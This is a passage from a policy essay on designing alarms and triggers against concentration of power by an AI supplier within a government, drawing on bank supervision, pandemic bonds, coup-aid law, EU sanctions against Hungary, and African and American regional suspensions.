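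Publishing a probability with each warning may help more. Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth how they would respond to tornado warnings. With an ordinary warning, 80% would take costly action. When the warning gave a probability, 19% would act if it was 25%, and 84% would act if it was 100%. Legislators could likewise respond differently to "a 14% chance" than to a warning with no probability. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) also recommends transparency to limit scepticism.

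Weather is an imperfect comparison, though, because people know within hours whether a tornado came, while an alarm about a company's hold over a government may stay unresolved for years. In the meantime, the company and its opponents can dispute whether the alarm was false.

### Cheap first steps and independent confirmation

The formula can give each response its own threshold. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three for increasingly serious actions, which matters here because a needless request for records does far less harm than a needless ban. Suppose a miss does four times as much harm as a needless ban. The cut-off for a ban is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, so an alarm with a 14% chance of being right doesn't justify one. If a needless request for records does a tenth as much harm as a needless ban, and a warranted request prevents a quarter of the harm from a miss, the cut-off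 for a request is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25 × 4), or about 9%. The same alarm therefore justifies the request, which officials can also withdraw.

Such a step can produce a second piece of evidence. If an independent check is as accurate as the first alarm, it would confirm 64 of the 80 true alarms in the table above and about 25 of the 495 false ones. A confirmed alarm would then have a 72% chance of being true. The next table gives the total cost over the 10,000 cases, measured in units of one false alarm and excluding the cost of the checks.

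| Policy | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 2,000 | 400 |
| Act on every alarm | 895 | 575 |
| Act only on confirmed alarms | 745 | 169 |

Checking is the best policy in both columns if the burden of each check is less than about a quarter of that of a false alarm. But it misses 16 real dangers that the first alarm caught. A three-month check could also come too late if a company's lead is growing every week, so the authorities would need a temporary measure to keep the situation from getting worse while they wait.

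The 72% holds only if the second indicator is independent of the first. If both use the same source and the second repeats the first in half of all cases, it confirms 72 true alarms and 260 false ones. A confirmed alarm then has only a 22% chance of being true. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider early-warning models with uncorrelated indicators practically non-existent.

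Correlated indicators mislead when they tend to be wrong at the same time, but the correlation is harmless when they rise together because the danger is real. For example, three newspapers that report the same leaked estimate of a company's computing capacity provide only one piece of evidence. Timed experiments on the company's research speed, or a drill in which a ministry works without AI, would confirm an alarm better because they produce new data instead of reusing the figures that triggered it.

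## Automatic triggers and discretionary judgement

Once an alarm is confirmed, a trigger can make the response automatic, or officials can decide what to do. Economists have long argued over which works better, and governments have tried versions of both in responding to failing banks, epidemics, coups and budget deficits.

A hypothetical government has 20 security tasks, such as screening travellers, sorting intelligence and guiding drones. Two years ago one company's AI model handled six of them, and now it handles 11. The law sets a threshold at half of the tasks, so the government has just crossed it.

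### The case for automatic triggers

Officials who are free to choose will be tempted to wait. Acting against the supplier would disrupt border checks this month, while the danger is uncertain and may only appear under the next minister. American bank supervisors used to behave this way. They had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards and found that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them.

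The company or government under scrutiny can also lobby officials while they hesitate. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan list protection from political pressure as one of the main advantages of triggers, because such pressure can build quickly once a crisis begins. An AI supplier would be well placed to exert pressure, since its engineers may work inside the ministries that would have to act against it.

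Delaying action helps whoever is gaining power. An AI supplier gets stronger while supervisors wait, whereas a failing bank gets weaker. With each task that moves to the supplier's model, the staff who used to do the work leave and the model becomes more expensive to replace.

A rule fixed in advance is meant to remove the choice to wait. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they expect the government to find houses worth protecting once they are standing, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The plan to refuse protection is time-inconsistent, which means that it was best when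 the government made it but no longer is when the time comes to carry it out.

The AI supplier is in the same position as the people who build on the flood plain. Suppose the government has threatened to replace the supplier if it takes on more than half of the tasks. Once the supplier passes that limit, replacing it would cost $5 billion, and the government puts the expected harm from staying dependent at $3 billion. A minister who compares the two figures will keep the supplier. The supplier can predict this, so the threat doesn't deter it. If replacement were certain, a supplier that wanted to keep its contracts would stop at half of the tasks, and the government would avoid both the cost of replacement and the harm from dependence.

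This argument is sound when someone is deliberately gaining power and can foresee the response. It is weaker when ministries and companies slowly become dependent, because there is no plan for a threat to deter. A government can also repeal its own rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to such rules might take effect only after two years, but a president who controls the legislature could abolish the delay too.

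Their conclusion also supports triggers less than it seems to. They thought that until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle, governments should keep to steady policies, such as constant tax rates, rather than intervene actively. Nobody has a tested theory of AI power concentration either. The nearest equivalent of a steady policy is a permanent cap on any supplier's share, which would block the eleventh contract before anyone signed it.

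### The case for discretion

According to an older argument, discretion can't do worse than a rule, because officials can always choose whatever the rule would have required. The economist Stanley Fischer writes that this argument weakened the general case for rules until 1977. Kydland and Prescott answered it that year for situations where other people anticipate the government's choices, but discretion has other advantages.

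Automatic triggers can miss new dangers. Madhav and colleagues warn that people who design triggers tend to prepare for the most recent crisis. For instance, a threshold on one supplier's share would miss three suppliers whose models all obey the same minister. An official who was free to look at the whole situation might notice the connection.

Judgement is also needed because the indicators are weak. When the danger is rare, most alarms are likely to be false, so an automatic penalty would mostly hit harmless cases. For example, the supplier's share of the tasks may have passed half because its only rival went bankrupt. In that case, a penalty would leave the government with nobody to guide its drones.

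A known rule is also easier to game. If the ministry splits four of the nine tasks that the supplier doesn't handle into two each, the supplier's share falls to 11 of 24 tasks, or 46%, and the government is back under the threshold although the supplier does the same work. Keeping the threshold secret would make gaming harder, but then outsiders couldn't check whether officials had applied it.

Finally, someone needs to be accountable when a government coerces a company. A company that loses its contracts should be able to hear the reasons and challenge them in court. If the penalty is automatic, the minister can blame the formula, and the legislators who wrote it knew nothing about the particular case. This argument for discretion is strong for bans and fines but weak for requests for records, which impose little burden.

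### Bank capital and prompt corrective action

In its 1991 report, GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force supervisors to act. Congress adopted a version called prompt corrective action the same year. A bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, determines what supervisors must do.

| Category | Capital | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more of risk-weighted assets | None |
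| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | No plan to restore capital |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 6% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The full rules include other capital ratios, and a bank that misses any one of them can drop a category. A critically undercapitalised bank can stay open only if its main regulator and the deposit insurer both agree and document why another course would work better than closing it.

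GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the system performed during the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first entering those categories. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

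These figures probably understate what the rule achieved, because they leave out banks that raised capital early to avoid the lower categories. But the rule depended on capital, a late indicator that falls only after loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the banks that failed did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. GAO found that measures of loan quality and ready cash gave useful earlier warnings.

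Supervisors often failed to use their own judgement to act sooner, even when they could have. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for an average of over a year before they failed. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or entered the lower categories.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified problems as early as 2018 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both failed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. But the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable point at which to move from a warning to an order. GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as poor management or exposure to interest rates. Congress had not done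 so by February 2026.

In monitoring AI power concentration, the closest equivalent to bank capital is probably open defiance of a court or legislature. This happens late in the process, so a trigger based on it would come too late, as capital triggers did for banks. The supplier's share of security tasks and the number of cases officials can handle without AI in a drill both change earlier.

### The pandemic bonds

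The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, left very little to judgement. If an epidemic met fixed conditions, investors would lose some of their money, which would go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists conditions including at least 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, a growing number of cases, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

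China reported Covid-19 to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019, so the waiting period alone ruled out a payment before late March. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, put the minimum delay at more than 14 weeks, including the time needed to measure growth. On 17 April 2020 an independent company reported that the outbreak had met every condition. The bonds and related insurance contracts then paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

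The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, so the money was not as late for them as it looks. This is at best a partial defence, because poor countries had few tests, which made reported cases a bad guide to how far the virus had spread, and because money for containment does most good while cases are still rare.

The bonds, which had automatic triggers, paid nothing for the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it stayed almost entirely within one country. The scheme's separate cash fund, whose governing body could decide case by case, provided $50 million.

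Madhav and colleagues think the conditions became so complicated because recipients wanted money early, while investors wanted firm proof that an epidemic was under way. A trigger for AI power concentration would go through similar bargaining. The companies and ministries it covered would ask for more proof before it took effect, and each extra condition would sound reasonable but delay the trigger.

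### Coups and deficits that officials chose not to find

US law bars several kinds of aid to a government after a military coup deposes an elected leader. Congress first wrote the restriction for El Salvador in 1984 and extended it to all countries a year later, according to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État*. The website Lawfare explains that the facts trigger the law, whatever anyone calls them, so on paper officials have little choice.

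In practice, someone has to determine that the law's conditions have been met, and the law sets no deadline for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) lists cases in which officials avoided making that determination. In Egypt in 2013, the army deposed an elected president and suspended the constitution, but the State Department never issued a decision on whether this was a coup. Congress later made aid to Egypt available despite such restrictions. After soldiers forced the president of Honduras into exile in 2009, the department called it a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", although it did suspend aid.

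Soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023. American officials, who had a drone base there to protect, at first avoided the word "coup", but the restriction was in effect by October, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Congress had recently added a waiver that lets the Secretary of State continue individual programmes for reasons of national security. The waiver may have made it easier to formally find a coup in Niger than in Egypt, though the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

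The automatic penalty moved discretion to an earlier step, where the public could see less of it. A ministry that stood to lose its AI supplier automatically would have the same incentive to avoid the trigger, and could do so by deciding that guiding drones is not a "security task".

The EU's procedure against excessive budget deficits failed at a later step. The Council of member states' ministers had formally found that France and Germany had excessive deficits and had given both a deadline to correct them. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended the next step, finding their measures inadequate and ordering them to do more. The vote fell short of the required majority, and the ministers put both procedures on hold.

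The European Court of Justice, in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), annulled the ministers' conclusions because they had departed from their own rules, but it accepted that the procedure stalls when there is no majority. In December 2004 the European Commission concluded that both countries were on track and that no further steps were necessary. The procedure stopped because each step needed a majority among governments that might one day want the same leniency, not because the figures were in doubt.

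### Automating the inquiry and automating the penalty

The EU monitors economic imbalances with a scoreboard of indicators, each with a threshold. For the current account, the thresholds are a surplus above 6% of GDP or a deficit above 4%, averaged over three years. The Commission normally carries out an in-depth review of countries whose figures stand out. This is not quite automatic, because the law forbids the Commission to draw conclusions from a mechanical reading of the scoreboard. Fines require several further decisions.

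The Commission has applied the reviews even to Germany, the most powerful member. Germany's surplus passed the 6% threshold, and a 2014 review classed it as an imbalance. But the surplus stayed above the threshold for the rest of the decade, and in the scoreboard's first ten years the Commission never opened the procedure that can lead to fines.

An inquiry is much better suited to an automatic trigger than a penalty, because it is a small first step that even an uncertain alarm can justify. Officials also have less reason to avoid a finding that leads only to questions. For the government that relies on one supplier for 11 tasks, passing the threshold could automatically give an auditor access to the contracts and to the records of who can alter or suspend the model. People who can be questioned about their decision would still decide whether to cancel any contracts.

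The bank cases show the limit of this solution. Supervisors knew about the problems at Silicon Valley Bank for years, so another inquiry would have added little. A monitor also has to make sure somebody decides what to do once the facts are known. Guided discretion, reversed voting and time limits do this in different ways, and a law can combine them.

### Guided discretion

Under guided discretion, crossing a threshold creates a presumption in favour of a set response, and officials must explain any departure from it. The countercyclical buffer for banks works roughly like this, and so does the exception to the 90-day rule for closing them. In the AI case, the ministry could be presumed to move at least one task to another supplier, or back to its own staff, within a year. The minister could still leave all 11 tasks with the current supplier, but would have to give reasons, for example that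 the only rival model had failed its safety tests.

A minister who wants to depend on a supplier can always find a reason to. The law should therefore require a second body to agree to any departure from the presumption, as it does when supervisors want to keep a failing bank open. In security matters, some reasons will be secret, but the ministry could still publish that it had departed from the presumption and show the full reasons to a parliamentary committee. If the ministry gave the same reason three years in a row, the committee could ask what it had done to find another supplier.

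### Reversed voting

After the failure of 2003 and the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU changed the default. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), a fine that the Commission recommends against a euro country takes effect unless the ministers reject it by a qualified majority within ten days. The table compares the two defaults for a committee of nine members that needs six votes for a decision.

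| Members for action | Members against | Ordinary voting: six must vote for | Reversed voting: six must vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Action | Action |
| 5 | 4 | No action | Action |
| 4 | 5 | No action | Action |
| 3 | 6 | No action | No action |

An auditor's recommendation to stop moving tasks to an AI supplier could take effect after ten days unless six members of a parliamentary committee voted against it. Four allies of the supplier could block action under ordinary voting, but under this reversed voting they would need two more votes. Members who abstained would no longer help to block action. A governing party with six seats could still block the recommendation, but its members would have to do so on the record.

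Reversed voting also gives a lot of power to whoever makes the proposal, as Portugal's case showed. In July 2016 the ministers found that Portugal had not taken effective action against its deficit, which exposed it to a fine of 0.2% of GDP, about €359 million. Portugal asked for a fine of zero. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) cancelled the fine because of Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its promises of further measures, although the ministers found no exceptional economic circumstances.

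The Commission had proposed cancelling the fine, and Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* reported that the member states were unwilling to overturn this. The rule was meant to make fines hard to block, but it could not produce one when the Commission didn't want it. There were reasonable grounds for leniency, since Portugal had cut its deficit by more than 5% of GDP between 2010 and 2014. But if a president appointed the auditor in the AI case, the auditor might never recommend anything. The law could guard against this by setting the default measure itself, so that the committee would have to vote to stop it even if the auditor made no recommendation.

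### Time limits for a reasoned answer

Portugal's case took four weeks from the finding to the decision. The regulation gave the Commission 20 days to recommend a fine, Portugal 10 days to submit a reasoned request, and the ministers 10 days to reject the Commission's recommendation. The US coup law has no such deadlines. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should add one for the finding, and whether independent third parties should have a role in it.

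A deadline has little effect unless the law also specifies what happens when officials miss it. In the AI case, the ministry could have 30 days to report who can alter or suspend the model and how well the ministry's staff cope without it. Until it reported, the ministry could not give the supplier more tasks. The 11 existing tasks would continue, so a late report would not stop border checks. In an emergency, the minister could give the supplier one more task for 14 days, and only the committee could extend that period.

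Deadlines that are too short produce poor answers. Ten days may be enough for a finance ministry that has argued about its deficit for years, but testing whether another model could take over 11 security tasks would probably take months. The ministry responsible for those tasks could have 30 days to supply its records and six months to supply the test results, and the freeze on new tasks would stay in place until both had arrived.

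The answers also have to be true. The EU can fine a country up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt, whether deliberately or through serious negligence. Fining a ministry would only move public money around, so it would be better to make the official who signs the report personally liable for false statements. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice when a policymaker broke them. A 30-day limit is that simple, because anyone can see on day 31 that a report is missing, but checking whether a report is accurate still takes an auditor with access to the ministry's systems.

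## Lessons from regimes that protect democracy

A trigger in national law works only while someone in the country can still enforce it. When the government is gaining too much power, the ministry, the auditor and the parliamentary committee may all answer to the same leader. Several international organisations have tried to solve this problem by letting other governments step in. Their rules concern elections, courts and coups, not AI, but the organisations have applied them for decades to leaders who did not want oversight.

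### The EU's unused sanction

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows member states to act against a government that breaches the Union's values, such as democracy and the rule of law. Ministers can declare a clear risk of a serious breach with a four-fifths majority, or 21 of the other 26 governments, but this carries no penalty. To suspend a country's voting rights, the leaders of all the other member states must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The accused government has no vote in either decision.

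The European Commission opened the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other. A single vote could block sanctions, so barring each government from voting on its own case achieved nothing, because the other could still veto.

Ministers held hearings on Hungary for years without ever voting on the four-fifths finding, which doesn't require unanimity, so the unanimity rule doesn't fully explain the failure. A likely reason is that governments dislike judging another government whose vote they may soon need. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) notes that ministers left the case open again in June, although a new Hungarian government was by then working to satisfy them. The Croatian news site tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026) reports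 that Parliament might end the case in early 2027.

The Commission also publishes an annual Rule of Law Report on the courts, corruption, the media and other checks on power in each member state. The report has included recommendations since 2022, but it sets no thresholds, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. The EU mainly uses it as evidence when considering whether to withhold money.

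### How the EU tied the rule of law to its budget

The legal scholar Kirst traces the idea of making EU funds conditional on the rule of law to the Commission's justice department in 2017, by which time officials had recognised that Article 7 wasn't working. The idea led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), usually called the Conditionality Regulation. Under it, the Council of ministers can suspend EU funds if breaches of the rule of law harm the EU budget, or seriously risk harming it, "in a sufficiently direct way".

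The regulation sets a time limit for nearly every step. The table shows how the regulation worked in Hungary, the only country the EU has used it against.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Date in the Hungarian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Commission | None | 27 April 2022 |
| Reply | Accused government | One to three months | 27 June to 5 July 2022 |
| Notice of planned measures | Commission | About one month | 20 July 2022 |
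| Comments on the measures | Accused government | One month | 22 August 2022 |
| Proposal | Commission | One month | 18 September 2022 |
| Decision | Council | One month, or three in exceptional cases | 15 December 2022 |
| Reassessment | Commission | One year | 13 December 2023 |

The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The accused government keeps its vote under the regulation but can't block a decision alone. It can ask for a discussion among the EU's leaders, which should normally delay the decision by no more than three months. The Commission's first draft, in 2018, went further by using reversed voting, but the member states removed that provision.

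Hungary and Poland still managed to delay the regulation before it applied to anyone. In late 2020 they held up the EU's seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, which needed unanimous approval. To get their votes, the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not propose any measures under the regulation until the European Court of Justice had ruled on it.

The Court dismissed both countries' challenges on 16 February 2022. It accepted that a state can't guarantee the lawful use of EU money if its prosecutors and courts don't work properly, so the EU could use its budget powers to respond. But it required a genuine link between the breach and the budget. The Commission sent Hungary its findings ten weeks later, shortly after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán won his fourth election in a row.

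### The Hungarian case

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)17* (2024) describes the systemic irregularities in public procurement, weak conflict-of-interest rules and weak prosecution of corruption that officials had found in Hungary. The Commission had issued recommendations and financial corrections to Hungary over such problems for more than ten years, so a lack of warning did not cause the delay.

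Hungary at first rejected every finding. On 19 July 2022, a day before the Commission announced its plan to propose sanctions, Hungary offered 17 remedial measures, including a new Integrity Authority to oversee EU-funded contracts. The Commission judged the measures adequate in principle but found serious gaps in how Hungary carried them out. It proposed suspending 65% of the money promised to three programmes for regional development, transport and the environment.

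The Council lowered this to 55%, or about €6.3 billion for the years up to 2027, which is nearly 4% of Hungary's annual GDP. Officially, the Council made the reduction in recognition of the steps Hungary had already taken. The reduction was also part of a bargain in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. The Council also barred new EU grants to "public interest trusts", the foundations that run about twenty Hungarian universities and whose boards included politicians from the governing party.

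The EU was withholding other money from Hungary under two further sets of rules.

| Rules | What Hungary had to fix | Money at stake | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality Regulation | Corruption, procurement and the university trusts | €6.3 billion | Council released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| Rules for regional funding | Independence of judges, academic freedom and other rights | Most of about €22 billion, which includes the €6.3 billion | Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023 |
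| Recovery fund | 27 "super-milestones" on corruption, courts and audits | About €10 billion | Commission partially cleared the payment in November 2026 |

The European Commission released €10.2 billion of cohesion funds to Hungary in December 2023, after Hungary had reformed its judiciary but also one day before a summit on Ukraine. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that the Hungarian government had tied its decisions at the summit to the blocked money. A few weeks earlier, the Commission had approved an advance of about €920 million from the recovery fund, although Hungary hadn't met its milestones. A spokesperson told Euronews (2023) that the advance was automatic and not a concession.

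According to *Court of auditors slams horse-trading with Orbán over rule of law* (Schickler, 2024), the EU's auditors doubted that the process had been free of politics and criticised the practice of offering Orbán funds in a deal over support for Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the €10.2 billion in March 2024.

On 12 December 2023, the day before the release, Hungary's parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office with wide powers to investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests. In February 2026, one of the Court's advocates general, who advise the judges, concluded that the office's powers broke EU law and could lead journalists to censor themselves. The case is instructive for a monitor because the condition the Commission was checking in 2023 concerned the independence of judges, so Hungary could meet it while setting up a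 new way to put pressure on critics.

The €6.3 billion stayed frozen. Hungary notified the Commission of a new law on the university trusts in December 2024, but the Commission found that the law did not remove the conflicts of interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. Meanwhile, the amount was shrinking, because each year's suspended money expires permanently two years later. If the €6.3 billion was spread evenly over the six years from 2022 to 2027, each year's share was €1.05 billion. Losing the 2022 and 2023 shares would leave €4.2 billion, the amount Hungary later got back.

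On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. In May Magyar and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on reforms that could release €16.4 billion in EU funds. The reforms include joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and ending the university trusts (Euronews, 2026). The government says it amended more than 100 laws, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

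Hungary formally notified the Commission of its reforms in September (Law Society of Ireland, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026). The Council lifted the measures about five weeks later, which also restored Hungary's access to the EU's student exchange and research programmes (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). In November the Commission cleared part of the recovery money (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

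### Whether the sanctions changed anything

Under Orbán, Hungary mostly did what the EU had asked for in writing. It set up the Integrity Authority and an anti-corruption task force, made more politicians declare their assets, and reduced the share of EU-funded contracts with only one bidder to the agreed level. The European Commission cites this as proof that its procedure works, but in the same document it says that the risk to the EU budget in December 2023 was as high as when the Council froze the money.

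Outside evidence is no more encouraging. Transparency International's corruption index, published in February 2026, ranked Hungary joint last in the EU, with its lowest score so far. The index measures perceptions, so it can't show whether a particular reform worked, but it gives no sign that corruption fell overall. In *The rule of law in the EU* (2024), the European Court of Auditors called the new framework an improvement but said risks remained. According to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors warn about political considerations when protecting EU funding*, the auditors found that the framework still did not fully protect EU money.

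The big change came from voters. The frozen funds may have helped, because Magyar campaigned on getting them released. But Hungary also had high inflation, a stagnant economy and a series of scandals, and nobody can tell from a single case how much each of these mattered.

The sanctions also hurt people who had no part in the breaches. Students, for example, lost their exchange places because of who sat on their universities' boards. The regulation requires governments to keep paying the final recipients of suspended funds. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that this protected nobody in Hungary, because the Council suspended the money before the programmes had started, when no recipient yet had a right to it.

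Deciding when to lift sanctions is also hard. The EU took nearly eight months to freeze the money after sending its findings, but only about five weeks to release it after Hungary's notification. Wahl cites the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who warn that the EU unfroze Poland's funds too quickly after the 2023 election there and should pay only when new laws are being applied. They have a point, since in July 2026 the Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments for high-level corruption in Hungary. But withholding money from a reforming government for years would punish voters for electing it. The EU could avoid both mistakes by releasing the money in portions as courts begin to decide cases.

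### What the link to money made possible

Article 7 required the other governments to agree unanimously before punishing a member state, whereas under the Conditionality Regulation a qualified majority could withhold money the EU had not yet paid out. Hungary couldn't stop this by refusing to cooperate. The evidence was also easier to defend, because auditors can count contracts with a single bidder, while governments can keep arguing about whether a country respects democratic values.

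The same link to the EU budget limited what the EU could act on. Halász's *The Evolution of Fiscal Conditionality in EU Law* argues that the regulation protects the budget, not the rule of law in general. The Commission was also pursuing Hungary over media freedom, academic freedom and the rights of civil society groups, but treated these cases as irrelevant to the frozen €6.3 billion. In the regulation's first three years, the Commission received nearly 300 letters and complaints about various countries, and none led to a procedure. Some concerned problems that didn't involve EU money.

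A government that took over the courts and the press could therefore keep most of its EU funds if it spent them honestly. The president in Forethought's scenario could too, as long as the contracts for the loyal AI systems went through a fair tender and were paid for with national money.

A ruling of 21 April 2026 may widen the EU's options. The Court found that a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and gender identity breached the treaty's values directly, as well as specific EU rules. It had never done this before, and it limited such findings to manifest and particularly serious breaches. The judgment came nearly five years after parliament passed the law and nine days after the government responsible lost power.

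### Coups and sanctions in Africa

The African Union (AU) acts against an "unconstitutional change of government". A 2000 declaration by its predecessor listed four kinds: a military coup, a takeover by mercenaries, a takeover by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing a fair election. A charter adopted in 2007 added changes to the constitution that violate the principles of democratic change of government, so on paper the AU's rules also cover presidents who abolish term limits.

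The AU's Peace and Security Council, made up of 15 governments, decides whether to suspend a country. It has often suspended countries within days of a coup but appears never to have done so over a constitutional amendment. In Guinea, for example, President Alpha Condé held a referendum in March 2020 on a new constitution that allowed him to run for a third term, which he won that October. The AU did not suspend Guinea. When soldiers overthrew Condé on 5 September 2021, ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, suspended the country after three days and the AU after five.

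Even clear seizures of power sometimes go unpunished. When Chad's president died in April 2021, a military council led by his son took over and dissolved parliament, although the constitution gave the interim presidency to the head of parliament. The African Union did not suspend Chad, whose army was a key partner against jihadist groups in the region.

The AU's charter also bars people who carried out a coup from running in the election that ends the crisis. This rule has not always been enforced, so an election can end a suspension while leaving power with the person who seized it. Andry Rajoelina, Madagascar's leader after the 2009 takeover, had to sit out the 2013 election, though he won the next one. But the AU readmitted Egypt in 2014 after the general who had removed the elected president won the presidency, and Gabon in 2025 in similar circumstances.

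ECOWAS can suspend a member, and its governments can also close their borders and stop trade with it. Most of its French-speaking members share a central bank that can freeze a government's accounts. Its best result came in the Gambia, where President Yahya Jammeh lost the December 2016 election, accepted defeat and then rejected the result. ECOWAS troops entered the country in January 2017, and he left within days.

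Sanctions achieved much less in Mali. In January 2022, after the junta proposed staying in power for up to five years, ECOWAS closed the borders, stopped most trade and froze the government's accounts. It lifted the sanctions in July, when the junta promised elections by early 2024. The elections never took place, and in 2025 Mali's leader received a five-year term that can be renewed without a vote.

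After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and gave the junta a week to restore the president or face a possible invasion. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, said they would treat an invasion as a declaration of war against them too. ECOWAS did not invade. In January 2024 all three countries announced they were leaving ECOWAS, and a month later it lifted most of the sanctions on Niger even though the junta had not restored the president. The three formally left in January 2025.

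The Gambia was an unusually easy case. Senegal surrounds it on every side except the coast, the Gambian army didn't fight, and an elected successor was waiting to take office. Niger is far larger and had allies next door. The failed threat also did lasting damage, since the three countries where soldiers are most firmly in charge are no longer members of ECOWAS and it can't suspend them.

### Honduras, Venezuela and Paraguay

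The Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted in 2001, covers both sudden and gradual change. It applies to an "interruption" of the democratic order and to an "alteration" of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs democracy. If diplomacy fails after an interruption, two-thirds of the member states can suspend the country.

In Honduras, soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya on 28 June 2009 and flew him to Costa Rica. The OAS suspended the country six days later with no votes against. The new rulers stayed in power until a scheduled election produced a successor, and Zelaya never returned to office. The OAS readmitted Honduras in 2011, after a deal allowed him to return to the country. In 2015 the country's supreme court set aside the constitutional ban on re-election, and the sitting president won another term in a disputed 2017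 election. The head of the OAS called for a new election, but the members didn't suspend Honduras.

Venezuela's government took control of the courts and the electoral authority over many years, then used the courts to strip the opposition-led parliament of its powers. The OAS secretary general formally invoked the Inter-American Democratic Charter in May 2016. In June 2018, 19 countries supported a resolution that opened the way to suspension, 4 opposed it and 11 abstained. Suspension needed 24 votes, so an abstention helped Venezuela as much as a vote against. Venezuela had for years sold oil on generous terms to Caribbean states, some of which didn't support the resolution. By the time of the vote, it had already announced that it would leave the OAS.

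Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, can suspend members for a "rupture of the democratic order". It suspended Paraguay under this rule in June 2012, a week after the country's congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo in about two days. Congress followed the written procedure and gave his lawyers two hours to defend him, but it moved so fast that the neighbouring presidents saw the removal as a parliamentary coup. The Organization of American States did not suspend Paraguay.

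Mercosur's other members then used Paraguay's suspension to admit Venezuela, whose entry only the Paraguayan senate had been blocking. Their objection to Lugo's removal may have been sincere, but they also benefited from the suspension. A monitor's rules should therefore prevent members from deciding other disputed matters while an opponent is suspended.

### Sudden seizures and slow erosion

Critics of these regimes argue that they catch coups but miss leaders who weaken democracy from within. The cases mostly support this.

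| Case | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 2009 | Army removes the president | OAS suspension after six days |
| Guinea, 2021 | Army removes the president | ECOWAS suspension after three days |
| Chad, 2021 | Army installs the late president's son | No suspension |
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | President refuses to leave after losing | ECOWAS troops enter after about six weeks |
| Guinea, 2020 | President changes the constitution to run again | No suspension |
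| Venezuela, up to 2018 | Government strips parliament of its powers | Too few votes in the OAS to suspend |
| Hungary, from 2010 | Government weakens the courts and other checks | EU freezes funds after 12 years |

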